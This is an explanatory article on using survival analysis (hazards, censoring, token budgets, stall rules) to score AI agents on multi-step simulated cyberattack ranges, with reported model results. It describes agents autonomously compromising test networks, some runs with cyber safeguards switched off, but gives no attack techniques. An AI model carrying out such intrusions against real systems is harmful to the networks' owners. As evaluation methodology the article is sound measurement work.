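# Survival models for measuring how far AI agents get through multi-step cyberattack tests

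## Attack chains as tests, and the basic ideas of survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death, a machine's breakdown or a borrower's default. Its methods also work when time is measured in steps instead of days, which makes them useful for a common kind of AI evaluation. In these tests, an AI agent, a language model that works through a task on its own with software tools, tries to break into a simulated company network. The attack is a chain, an ordered list of steps, and many attempts stop partway through. Evaluators usually report the average number of steps an agent completed. Survival analysis uses the point at which each attempt ended, which the average doesn't show.

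The simulated network is called a cyber range. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes for testing AI, describe ranges as networks that experts build from hosts (individual computers), services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that one stage of the attack leads to the next. The attacker already has access to the network when the chain begins. Most of the published results come from the British institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

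### Why evaluators use long chains

In 2023, most evaluations of language models were sets of graded questions. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from the institute, AISI instead started with capture-the-flag challenges, before it used ranges. It wanted tests that ran automatically, because it often had only a short time with a new model before its release. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver passes by finding a weakness in a target system and using it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, and otherwise fails.

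Even the hardest of these puzzles test one skill at a time, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and network segments. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives this difference as the reason for building ranges. An agent that can solve each puzzle separately may still lose track of what it has found, or fail to recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier.

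The puzzles have also become too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025; a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* looked at the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of single challenges, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI deliberately set a low limit on text, but Mythos Preview still completed all six tasks every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. Anthropic left the public puzzle benchmark Cybench out of its June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5 because its scores no longer distinguished between models.

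Other evaluators use a similar mixture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, covers both end-to-end scenarios and "atomic" challenges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once, and its average success rate on the scenarios was 59%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a single success is enough to count an atomic challenge as solved, but the scenarios clearly leave more room for a better model to score higher.

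A chain also gives a more detailed result than a puzzle, which an agent either solves or doesn't. A chain of 32 steps has 33 possible results, from no steps completed to all of them, so the test can show a difference between two agents that both fail to finish.

### How a run works

A run is one attempt by one agent at the chain, from the start until the agent finishes, fails or is stopped by something. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up AISI's researchers used for their larger range. The agent follows a standard loop called ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning, issues a command to a tool, reads the result and repeats. It has the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software, plus some additional programs, and everything runs inside virtual machines. A long run produces far more text than a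 model can take in at once, so the software around the model condenses the earlier part of the record as the run goes on.

Evaluators check off each step of the chain as the agent completes it. They also set a token budget, and stop the run once the model has processed and produced that many tokens (words or fragments of words). AISI's budget on its ranges is usually 100 million tokens, and models were still gaining steps as they approached that limit, so a score on a range depends on both the model and the budget.

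At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Evaluators typically do ten runs per model, so a single lucky or unlucky run changes the completion rate by ten percentage points. This shortage of data affects every estimate that follows.

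### The two AISI ranges and their results

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The network has about 20 hosts in 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

"Cooling Tower" has 7 steps and, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports, simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It is shorter than The Last Ones but not easier. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in some of its runs but never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT section, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about how well the model would handle industrial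 equipment. The test's designers decide what counts as a step, and one step of Cooling Tower may demand far more than one step of The Last Ones.

The table gives the main published results. The April and May figures come from AISI, and the July figures come from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A dash means that AISI gave no number for the mean.

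| Date (2026) | Model | Range | Mean steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | – | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | – | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | – | 3 of 10 |
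| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| July | Most capable US models | The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 (the best two) |

The newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. Chance alone could explain the increase from 3 to 6 complete runs, because each count is out of only ten runs.

Neither range had defensive software or anyone monitoring the network and responding to the intrusion, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI therefore interpreted a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks when it is told to and given access. The results don't show whether a model could attack well-defended networks.

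AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The range's computers had automated protection, but there was still no human or AI team responding to incidents.

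Zero Energy does not fit in the table because it has no planted route, and so no fixed list of steps to count. Zorz notes that a misconfigured router on this range also let the agents reach protected internal systems without first getting through the outer machines. On a range with a fixed chain, a fault like this would let an agent reach a late step without attempting some of the earlier ones, so the record of the run would contain steps that the agent had neither passed nor failed. The formulas below assume that an agent attempts each step only after passing all the earlier ones.

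### Survival function, hazard and censoring

In a medical study, the survival function gives the probability that a patient is still alive after a certain time. On an attack chain, the step number takes the place of time, and a run "survives" a step by passing it. The survival function S(j) is the probability that a run passes at least j steps. It starts at S(0) = 1 and never rises as j increases. On The Last Ones, S(32) is the probability of completing all 32 steps. Three complete runs out of ten give an estimate of 0.3 for S(32).

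The hazard looks at one step at a time. It is the probability that a run ends at a step, given that the run got far enough to attempt it:

h(j) = P(run ends at step j, given that it attempted j)

A run that attempts step j therefore passes it with probability 1 − h(j). To pass three steps, a run has to pass the first, then the second having passed the first, then the third having passed the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives the survival function:

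S(j) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(j))

S(j) is the product of (1 − h(i)) for all i up to j. The steps don't need to be independent, because each hazard is defined only over the runs that got through every earlier step. The survival function also gives the hazard, as h(j) = 1 − S(j)/S(j − 1), as long as some runs reach step j.

Suppose that an agent makes ten runs at a chain of four steps, with these invented results:

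| Step | Runs that attempted it | Runs that ended there | Hazard h(j) | Survival S(j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Steps 2 and 4 each ended three runs, but step 4 is harder for this agent because only six runs attempted it and half of them failed. In a count of where runs stopped, the two steps would appear equally hard. Late steps tend to look easy in such counts because few runs reach them.

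Small hazards add up over a long chain. An agent that completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 30% of its runs has a geometric mean pass rate of about 96.3% per step (the 32nd root of 0.3). For an agent that completes 60% of its runs, the figure is about 98.4%. Reducing the average hazard per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the completion rate. The actual hazards may be very uneven, with most steps stopping almost no runs and a few stopping many.

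AISI's curves suggest such unevenness. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, which would show up as a high hazard just after that step. A high hazard shows where the difficulty is, but as AISI points out, the record of steps doesn't show whether an agent lacks the technical skill for a particular step or can no longer plan and carry on over such a long task.

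The runs described so far either finished or failed, but something outside a run can also stop it before its result is known. Statisticians call such a run censored. The term comes from studies in which some patients move away or are still alive when the study closes, so the researchers know only that these patients lived at least that long. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in eleven runs before an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test halted the twelfth. Scoring the model at 11 out of 12 would count a technical fault as a failure of the model, while scoring it at 11 out of 11 would ignore whatever the agent had achieved before the fault.

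Survival analysis uses the steps that a censored run passed before it was cut off. Suppose a server fault caused one of the three endings at step 4 in the invented example. If the evaluators count that run as a failure, the estimated chance of completing the chain stays at 3/10, or 0.30. If they discard the run, the estimate becomes 3/9, or 0.33. But the run passed steps 1 to 3, so survival analysis counts it at those steps and removes it only from the risk set of step 4, the group of runs that attempted the step and whose outcome there is known. That leaves five runs at step 4, of which two failed, so the hazard is 0.40 and the estimated chance of completing the chain is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

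This calculation is fair if the fault could have struck any run that had reached step 4. A server failure usually meets that condition, but running out of tokens, the most common reason for stopping a run from outside, often does not. An agent that uses up 100 million tokens at step 20 has probably been struggling there, and would have been less likely to pass the step than an agent that arrived with most of its budget left. Censoring is called informative when it is related in this way to how the run would have continued. It biases the usual estimates, in this case making the chance of success look too high.

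## What the average number of steps leaves out

The survival function determines the mean number of steps completed, but many different survival functions have the same mean. Agents with the same mean can therefore fail at different steps and have very different chances of finishing.

### The mean as a sum

Let K be the number of steps that a run completes on a chain of n steps. To count K, go through the steps in order and add 1 for each step that the run passed. Averaged over many runs, step j adds the probability that a run gets past it, which is S(j). So

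mean steps completed = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

In the invented four-step example above, the survival probabilities were 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30, which add up to 2.4. Counting run by run gives the same answer. One run completed no steps, three completed one, three completed three and three completed all four, for a total of 24 steps in ten runs, or 2.4 per run.

The mean number of steps is the area under the survival curve. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the same kind of graph for reinforcement learning, plotting the fraction of runs above each possible score. In that field, programs learn by trial and error, and researchers often have only three to ten runs per task. They prefer the graph to a table of means partly because a mean gives an incomplete picture when scores fall into separate clusters.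 Attack chains can easily produce such clusters, for example when some runs finish and the rest stop halfway.

When a run uses up its tokens, published averages count the steps it has passed by then as its final result. S(j) in those averages is therefore the probability of passing j steps within the token budget.

The number of complete runs is enough to split a mean into two parts, even without the full curve. In AISI's April test of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, at 32 steps each, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. (AISI rounded the mean, so the average for those seven could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4.) The overall average of 22 lies between the two groups and may not match any single run. The split can't be worked out from the mean alone, because ten runs averaging exactly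 22 steps could include anywhere from zero to six complete runs.

Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 4.8 of those six steps, and its other seven runs account for 1.2. This split understates Mythos Preview's lead in ordinary runs, because it compares its seven weakest runs with all ten of Opus 4.6's.

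Kimi K3's lead over Opus 4.6 depends on a single run. UK AISI / CAISI reported a mean of 17 steps and one complete run in ten, so the other nine averaged about 15.3 steps, slightly less than Opus 4.6's 16. A model that finishes 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not finishing at all in ten runs, so a repeat of the test could easily put Kimi K3 behind.

The same assessment gives an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable US models. If that figure covers the two models that finished six and seven of their ten runs, the seven runs they did not finish averaged 22 steps, the same as Mythos Preview's average across all its runs in April.

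### Two agents with the same mean

In this invented example, two agents each make ten runs at a chain of eight steps. A run ends when the agent completes the chain, gives up, uses up its token budget, or stalls, which means it has stopped making progress according to a rule the evaluators set in advance.

| Run | Agent A: steps completed | Agent A: ending | Agent B: steps completed | Agent B: ending |
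|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | stalled | 4 | stalled |
| 2 | 3 | gave up | 4 | stalled |
| 3 | 3 | stalled | 4 | stalled |
| 4 | 3 | stalled | 4 | stalled |
| 5 | 3 | budget | 5 | stalled |
| 6 | 5 | budget | 5 | stalled |
| 7 | 5 | stalled | 5 | stalled |
| 8 | 6 | stalled | 5 | stalled |
| 9 | 8 | complete | 5 | stalled |
| 10 | 8 | complete | 5 | stalled |

Each agent completed 46 steps in total, a mean of 4.6 per run. The numbers of A's runs that passed each step from 1 to 8 were 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2. For B they were 10, 10, 10, 10, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Each list adds up to 46, consistent with the identity.

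Agent A finished the chain twice, while all of B's runs ended at step 5 or 6. If the last step is full control of the network, only A has shown that it can do what the test is meant to detect. B is more dependable over the first half of the chain, and its developers would know where to look for the problem because its runs ended so close together.

Other one-number summaries don't show which agent can finish. The median is 4 steps for A and 5 for B, which ranks B higher even though it never finishes. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2.2 steps for A and 0.5 for B. It shows that A's results vary more, but not whether the variation comes from runs that finish or from runs that fail early. Both figures also treat the steps A reached in its two budget-limited runs as final results, whereas the Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve, treats those runs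 as censored.

### When the mean is enough

The mean of 4.6 steps describes agent B's results almost completely, because all its runs ended within one step of each other. Real results can be even more uniform. On Zero Energy, each of the three OpenAI models either solved the range in every completed run or never solved it, so a single success rate describes each model's results.

The mean also measures progress when no run completes the chain. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 finished The Last Ones, so both have a completion rate of zero, but GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. This matters most with small token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so below that budget only partial progress can distinguish the models.

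The mean is also fairly precise relative to its size because every run contributes to it. Agent A's mean has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.7 steps, or 15% of the mean. The agent's 20% completion rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the rate. The mean is simple to calculate and explain, and evaluators have good reason to keep publishing it alongside the number of runs that reached each step.

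### Bands and best runs

AISI's charts of The Last Ones plot the average number of steps against the tokens used, with a shaded band around each line from the lowest result to the highest. Such a band would distinguish agent A (2 to 8 steps) from agent B (4 to 5), but it depends on only two of the ten runs. Ten runs with A's mean and band could include anywhere from one to four complete 8-step runs. For example, the results could be one 8, one 2, four 4s and four 5s, or they could be four 8s, four 2s and two 3s.

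The band also tends to widen as evaluators add runs. In AISI's April chart, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had ten runs each up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. A model that finishes one run in ten on average has a 79% chance of at least one complete run in 15 attempts, 65% in ten and 41% in five. The top of the band can therefore differ between two equally able models because one had more attempts. The average can also shift where the number of runs changes partway along a line, because it covers a different set of runs from that point.

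A model's best run has the same weakness, and some lines in AISI's July chart follow a single best attempt. Agarwal and colleagues found a case in which this kind of scoring reversed a comparison. A game-playing algorithm called CURL appeared to beat one called DER, but CURL's researchers had scored it with a protocol that relied on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same protocol to DER, it scored far above CURL's published results.

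Even when every run succeeds, the best one can understate how much time and money a typical run takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

The best run is still useful for finding out whether a model can finish at all, and an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one success. But readers need to know how many attempts the model had to interpret that result.

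### What one more step is worth

The mean gives every step the same weight, however the test's designers divided the chain. Suppose they split step 5 of the eight-step chain into two smaller steps, and the runs that passed step 5 pass both while the rest pass neither. Agent A's mean rises from 4.6 to 5.1, because five of its ten runs passed that step. B's rises from 4.6 to 5.2, so B leads. If the designers split step 8 instead, A's mean rises to 4.8 and B's stays at 4.6, so A leads. The ranking therefore depends on how finely the designers divided each part of the attack, even when the agents perform the same. Reporting the mean as a percentage of the total number of steps doesn't fix this, since the total is the same for both agents.

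How much the mean rises also depends on which step the agent improves on. In the four-step example, the mean was 2.4 steps and the chance of finishing was 0.30. Suppose a new version of the agent always passes step 2 but is otherwise unchanged, and the runs this saves do as well on later steps as the others. The survival probabilities become 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45, so the mean rises to 3.15 and the chance of finishing to 0.45. If the new version always passes step 4 instead, the mean rises only to 2.7, but the chance of finishing doubles to 0.60. The second version finishes more often even though its mean is lower. Passing the last step adds at most one step to a run, while passing an early step also gives the run a chance to complete later ones.

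Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing how many attempts reached each stage. UK AISI / CAISI published the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone in ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 tasks, each based on a real software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but did not reach the most serious milestone on any task. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. These counts are much like a survival curve, with tasks in place of repeated runs.

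### Where GLM-5.2 stalled

A line showing the average number of steps reveals little about a failure. For example, GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, although AISI reported in July 2026 that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model.

The average number of steps can level off at 11 because most runs stopped after step 11, in which case the hazard at step 12 was high and that step deserves attention. But the average is also 11 if five of ten runs stopped after step 6 and the other five after step 16. In that case, no run stopped at step 12, and the difficult steps are 7 and 17.

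The record of steps doesn't show whether the stall came from a missing technical skill or from weak planning over long runs. AISI's other results suggest that weak planning is the more likely cause, since GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short, separate challenges at all four levels of difficulty.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model solved three short tasks that required several linked steps and a change of approach after a first failure. It solved none of the company's longer scenarios, although it often completed an early stage. Opus 4.6 did better on the same scenarios. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustained execution over long chains of steps.

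That is probably the better explanation, but the evidence for it comes from other tests. Two models can have similar average scores on AISI's 70 short challenges even if one of them lacks the skill that step 12 requires. Recording where each run ended would help, because endings scattered along the chain would be evidence against a single missing skill. Endings concentrated at one step would be less informative, since the agent might also fail there every time because the step depends on something it found much earlier and has since lost track of. A more direct test would start new runs just before the difficult step and give the agent everything it should have found by then. If the agent still failed, a long and cluttered record could not be the reason.

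## Steps, tokens and runs that are cut off

Evaluators can measure a run's progress by the steps the agent has passed or the tokens it has used. On the step clock, the event of interest is the end of the run, so a long wait for it is good. On the token clock, the event is passing the next step, so a long wait is bad.

A model can do well on one clock and badly on the other. For example, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones quickly but stalled after step 11.

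On the token clock, the token budget censors the wait for the next step. If an agent runs out after spending 30 million tokens on a step, evaluators know only that it needed more than 30 million, assuming it could pass the step at all. On the step clock, evaluators can either count the stop as the end of the run, as published averages do, or treat the run as censored and try to estimate how far it would have gone with more tokens.

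### Expected steps at any budget

In this invented example, an agent makes five runs at a chain of three steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The table gives the total tokens used, in millions, when the agent passed each step.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 60 | complete |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 45 | complete |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | – | budget |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 90 | complete |
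| 5 | 30 | – | – | budget |

Let T(j) be the number of tokens that a run needs to pass step j, counted from the start of the run. If the agent would never pass the step, T(j) is infinite. A run has passed step j within a budget b exactly when T(j) ≤ b, so

expected steps within budget b = P(T(1) ≤ b) + P(T(2) ≤ b) + … + P(T(n) ≤ b)

This is the sum of survival probabilities from the previous section, calculated at a given token budget. By 25 million tokens, four of the five runs had passed step 1, two had passed step 2 and none had passed step 3, which gives 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.2 steps. The same calculation gives 1.8 steps at 50 million tokens and 2.4 at 100 million. AISI's charts of average steps against tokens plot this sum.

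One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve, because every run of 100 million tokens contains a run of 50 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers the cost of security agents, recommends comparing budgets this way, by cutting the record of a completed run at a lower limit. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which is doubtful if it can see how much of its budget is left, as it could in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). Many agents may not look, however. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the agent checked the clock in only 10% of 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits.

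Researchers also count tokens differently. An agent sends much of its record back to the model at every turn, so a long run contains a lot of cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed and charges less for. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, count cached input in full. *Agent in a Bottle* gives it one-tenth the weight of new input and gives output double weight. A run with 90 million cached tokens, 8 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens comes to 100 million by the first method and 21 million by the second.

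### A model of the moves between steps

The counts above describe budgets up to the one tested. Evaluators need a model of how runs move from step to step if they want to see how many tokens runs use at each step or predict the result of a larger budget. In a multi-state model, the state of a run is the number of steps it has passed, and the run can move only to the next state or to an ending.

Suppose that for each million tokens an agent spends on a certain step, it has about an 8% chance of passing and a 2% chance of giving up. With an unlimited budget it would pass 80% of the time, because passing is four times as likely as giving up, and the hazard of the step would be 0.20. With u million tokens left, the chance of passing is

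0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.1u))

An agent that reaches the step with 10 million tokens left passes it in 50.6% of runs, gives up in 12.6% and runs out of tokens in 36.8%. With 30 million left, it passes in 76% of runs. If evaluators count running out of tokens as an ending, the step's hazard (the chance that a run ends there) is 0.49 with 10 million tokens left and 0.24 with 30 million. Late steps can look harder than they are because runs reach them with fewer tokens left.

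For a whole chain, the calculation adds up all the ways of dividing the budget between step j and the steps before it:

P(T(j) ≤ b) = sum over u of P(T(j − 1) = u) × F(j, b − u)

Here u is the number of tokens used before step j began, and F(j, v) is the probability of passing step j within v tokens of starting it. Working through the chain from step 1 gives every term in the sum for expected steps. Such a model is called semi-Markov if F depends only on the step and the tokens spent on it, not on what happened earlier in the run.

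If every step had the same pass rate and no agent gave up, the expected number of completed steps would rise in a straight line with the budget until runs began to finish. A curve that flattens before then means later steps take more tokens or some runs have stopped making progress.

Zheng and colleagues split the flattening into two parts in a similar way. The slope of a progress curve is the share of runs still working multiplied by their average rate of progress. On AutoLab, where the curve plots score against time, 28% of the late flattening came from runs that had ended and the rest from slower progress in the runs that continued. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last for progress per hour of the budget, but first and second for progress per hour worked. A comparison at a fixed budget mixes persistence with speed, and evaluators can separate the two only if they record when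 each run ended.

Security researchers modelled human attackers in a similar way long before AI agents existed, using working time instead of tokens. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) ran intrusion experiments and found that the times between breaches fitted a constant rate once attackers had learned about a system. McQueen and colleagues (2006) estimated the time to compromise a system from its known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. Holm (2014) studied intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers and found that distributions in which very long waits are more common fitted better than a constant rate.

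### Why a fixed budget can bias the estimates

Evaluators set the budget before a run starts and usually give every run the same one. For total tokens, the budget is as neutral as the infrastructure fault that halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, because the limit doesn't depend on how the run goes. The share of runs that passed step j within b tokens is therefore an unbiased estimate of P(T(j) ≤ b) for any b up to the limit.

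The bias appears when evaluators ask how many tokens a single later step takes. If G(i) is the number of tokens that a run spends on step i, the run can spend at most

b − (G(1) + G(2) + … + G(j − 1))

on step j before the budget stops it. This limit depends on the run's own history. Statisticians know the problem from studies of successive events, such as repeated infections, where the interval between two events is called a gap time. *Dependence modeling for recurrent event times subject to right-censoring with D-vine copulas* (2017) uses the term "induced dependent right-censoring", because the order of the events creates the dependence even when the end of the study has nothing to do with the patient.

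Suppose the evaluators had stopped the five runs in the table at 60 million tokens. Three runs would have reached step 3. Run 2 would have passed it after using 25 million tokens on that step, and run 1 after 35 million. Run 4 would have started it with only 20 million tokens left and run out. The Kaplan-Meier method would remove run 4 from the risk set at that point and estimate the chance of passing step 3 within 35 million tokens at 100%, because the other two runs both passed. But run 4 actually needed 50 million. It had also been slower than the other two on both earlier steps, which was already a reason to doubt that it would match them on step 3.

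*Nonparametric estimation of successive duration times under dependent censoring* (Wang and Wells, 1998) covers the general case of two successive durations. The Kaplan-Meier method validly estimates the first duration and the total, but not the second duration if the two are correlated. When the first duration is long, the second tends to be long too and is more likely to be cut off, so the estimate relies too heavily on quick cases.

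In their simulations, about half of the second durations were censored, and 31% truly lasted beyond a given point. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of that share averaged 26% when the correlation was mild (a Kendall's tau of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1) and 21% when it was stronger (0.5). With no correlation, the estimate had almost no bias. On an attack chain, this error would make late steps look quicker than they are.

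The correlation may also be negligible. *Bayesian estimation of a semiparametric recurrent event model* (2018) reports a tau of −0.017 between successive intervals to cancer in people from families with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that causes repeated cancers. I would not expect a negligible correlation in attack runs, because an agent that has cluttered its record or misunderstood the network early is likely to stay slow.

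 Evaluators can check by comparing the tokens that each run spent on successive steps.

One of the two usual remedies, used by Wang and Wells, is to weight each observation by one divided by its chance of escaping censoring, so that observations that were more likely to be censored count for more. This works when runs have different limits, but not when they all have the same one. With a limit of 60 million tokens, a run that reaches step 3 after 40 million has only 20 million left, so if the step takes 35 million, there will be no completed observation to give extra weight to.

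The other remedy is to model the whole process. *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017) notes that the problem disappears once researchers specify how one interval depends on another. For attack runs, the pass rate at each step could depend on the tokens used so far, or each run could have its own speed. The accuracy of the estimates then depends on that assumption, especially beyond the tested budget.

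AISI's April chart of The Last Ones raises a related problem, because some models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. If AISI picked five of the 15 at random to continue, the other ten were censored for reasons unrelated to their progress, and each observation from the five gets a weight of three after 10 million tokens. If it continued the most promising runs, the curve is too high beyond 10 million tokens and weighting doesn't correct it. AISI gives the number of runs but not how it chose which ones to continue.

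### How much the budget changes AISI's results

No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a run that stops at 10 million can provide evidence about the early steps but almost none about the chance of finishing.

Larger token budgets also help agents solve single challenges. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each time the budget doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points.

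Raising the token limit has an even larger effect on time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the most capable models. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

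A fixed token limit cuts off runs mostly on the longest tasks, because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a human expert would need, and found that the token count rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 each time the human time doubled. Counting every cut-off run as a failure therefore makes the horizon look shorter than it would be with more tokens.

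The budget is probably not the only constraint, though. If it were, this relationship suggests that 20 times the budget would allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. The longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its May results so that it could compare models over time. It acknowledged that the limit understates what the models can do, but without it they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Some of the test's difficulty therefore comes from the low limit instead of the tasks.

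A time limit can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limits of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to up to 32 times their original length. This closed most of the gap in tasks solved between a slower and a faster piece of agent software, both running OpenAI's models.

More tokens do not always help. On The Last Ones, three of the five models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. The paper defines levelling off as a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. With ten runs or fewer, one extra step in one run would exceed that threshold, so neither model completed another step in any run between 50 million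 and 100 million tokens.

Irregular's measure for choosing a budget is the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the five-run example, this is 245 million tokens with a limit of 50 million per run, 125 million with a limit of 90 million and 132 million with a limit of 100 million. It rises at the end because only runs that don't finish use the last 10 million tokens. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their harder challenges. The limit with the lowest cost per success may still be too low to find out what a model can do, since a few runs might succeed much later.

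### How a stall rule changes the result

When a run uses up its budget, evaluators may suspect that the agent stopped making progress long before. A stall rule defines what counts as a stall, such as 60 million tokens without passing a step. Under this rule, run 5 in the table stalled on step 2, where it used its last 70 million tokens. Run 3 had used only 30 million tokens on step 3 when its budget ran out, so it remains censored.

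The next table shows how the treatment of these two runs changes the estimate. The middle columns give the number of runs that ended at each step, out of the number in the risk set.

| Treatment of runs 3 and 5 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Estimated chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count as endings | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.60 |
| Run 5 stalled, run 3 censored | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0.80 |
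| Both censored | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

The 0.60 figure is the chance of finishing within 100 million tokens, and it requires no assumption about what would have happened after that. The other two figures are estimates of success with a larger budget. The estimate of 1.00 is hardly credible because it relies on the assumption that runs 3 and 5, the two slowest on step 1, would have done as well as the runs that finished. The estimate of 0.80 relies on the same assumption about run 3 alone.

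Evaluators can also use a stall rule to stop runs early and save money, but this can reduce how far the agent gets. If they stopped each run in the example after 40 million tokens without a new step, they would use 80 million fewer of the 395 million tokens. But runs 3 and 4 would each stop before passing another step, which would reduce the mean from 2.4 steps to 2.0 and the number of complete runs from three to two. If evaluators apply the rule only after the runs are over, they avoid this loss and can try several thresholds.

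AISI's researchers used a stall rule on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Their "repetition guard" ended a run when a separate language model judged that the agent had submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. When agents got no feedback on their answers, the guard ended 94% of runs on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 66% on Terminal-Bench, and the budget ended the rest. Without the guard, most of those runs would probably have continued until the budget stopped them, and an analyst would have treated them as censored. The researchers warn that the judge may be stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

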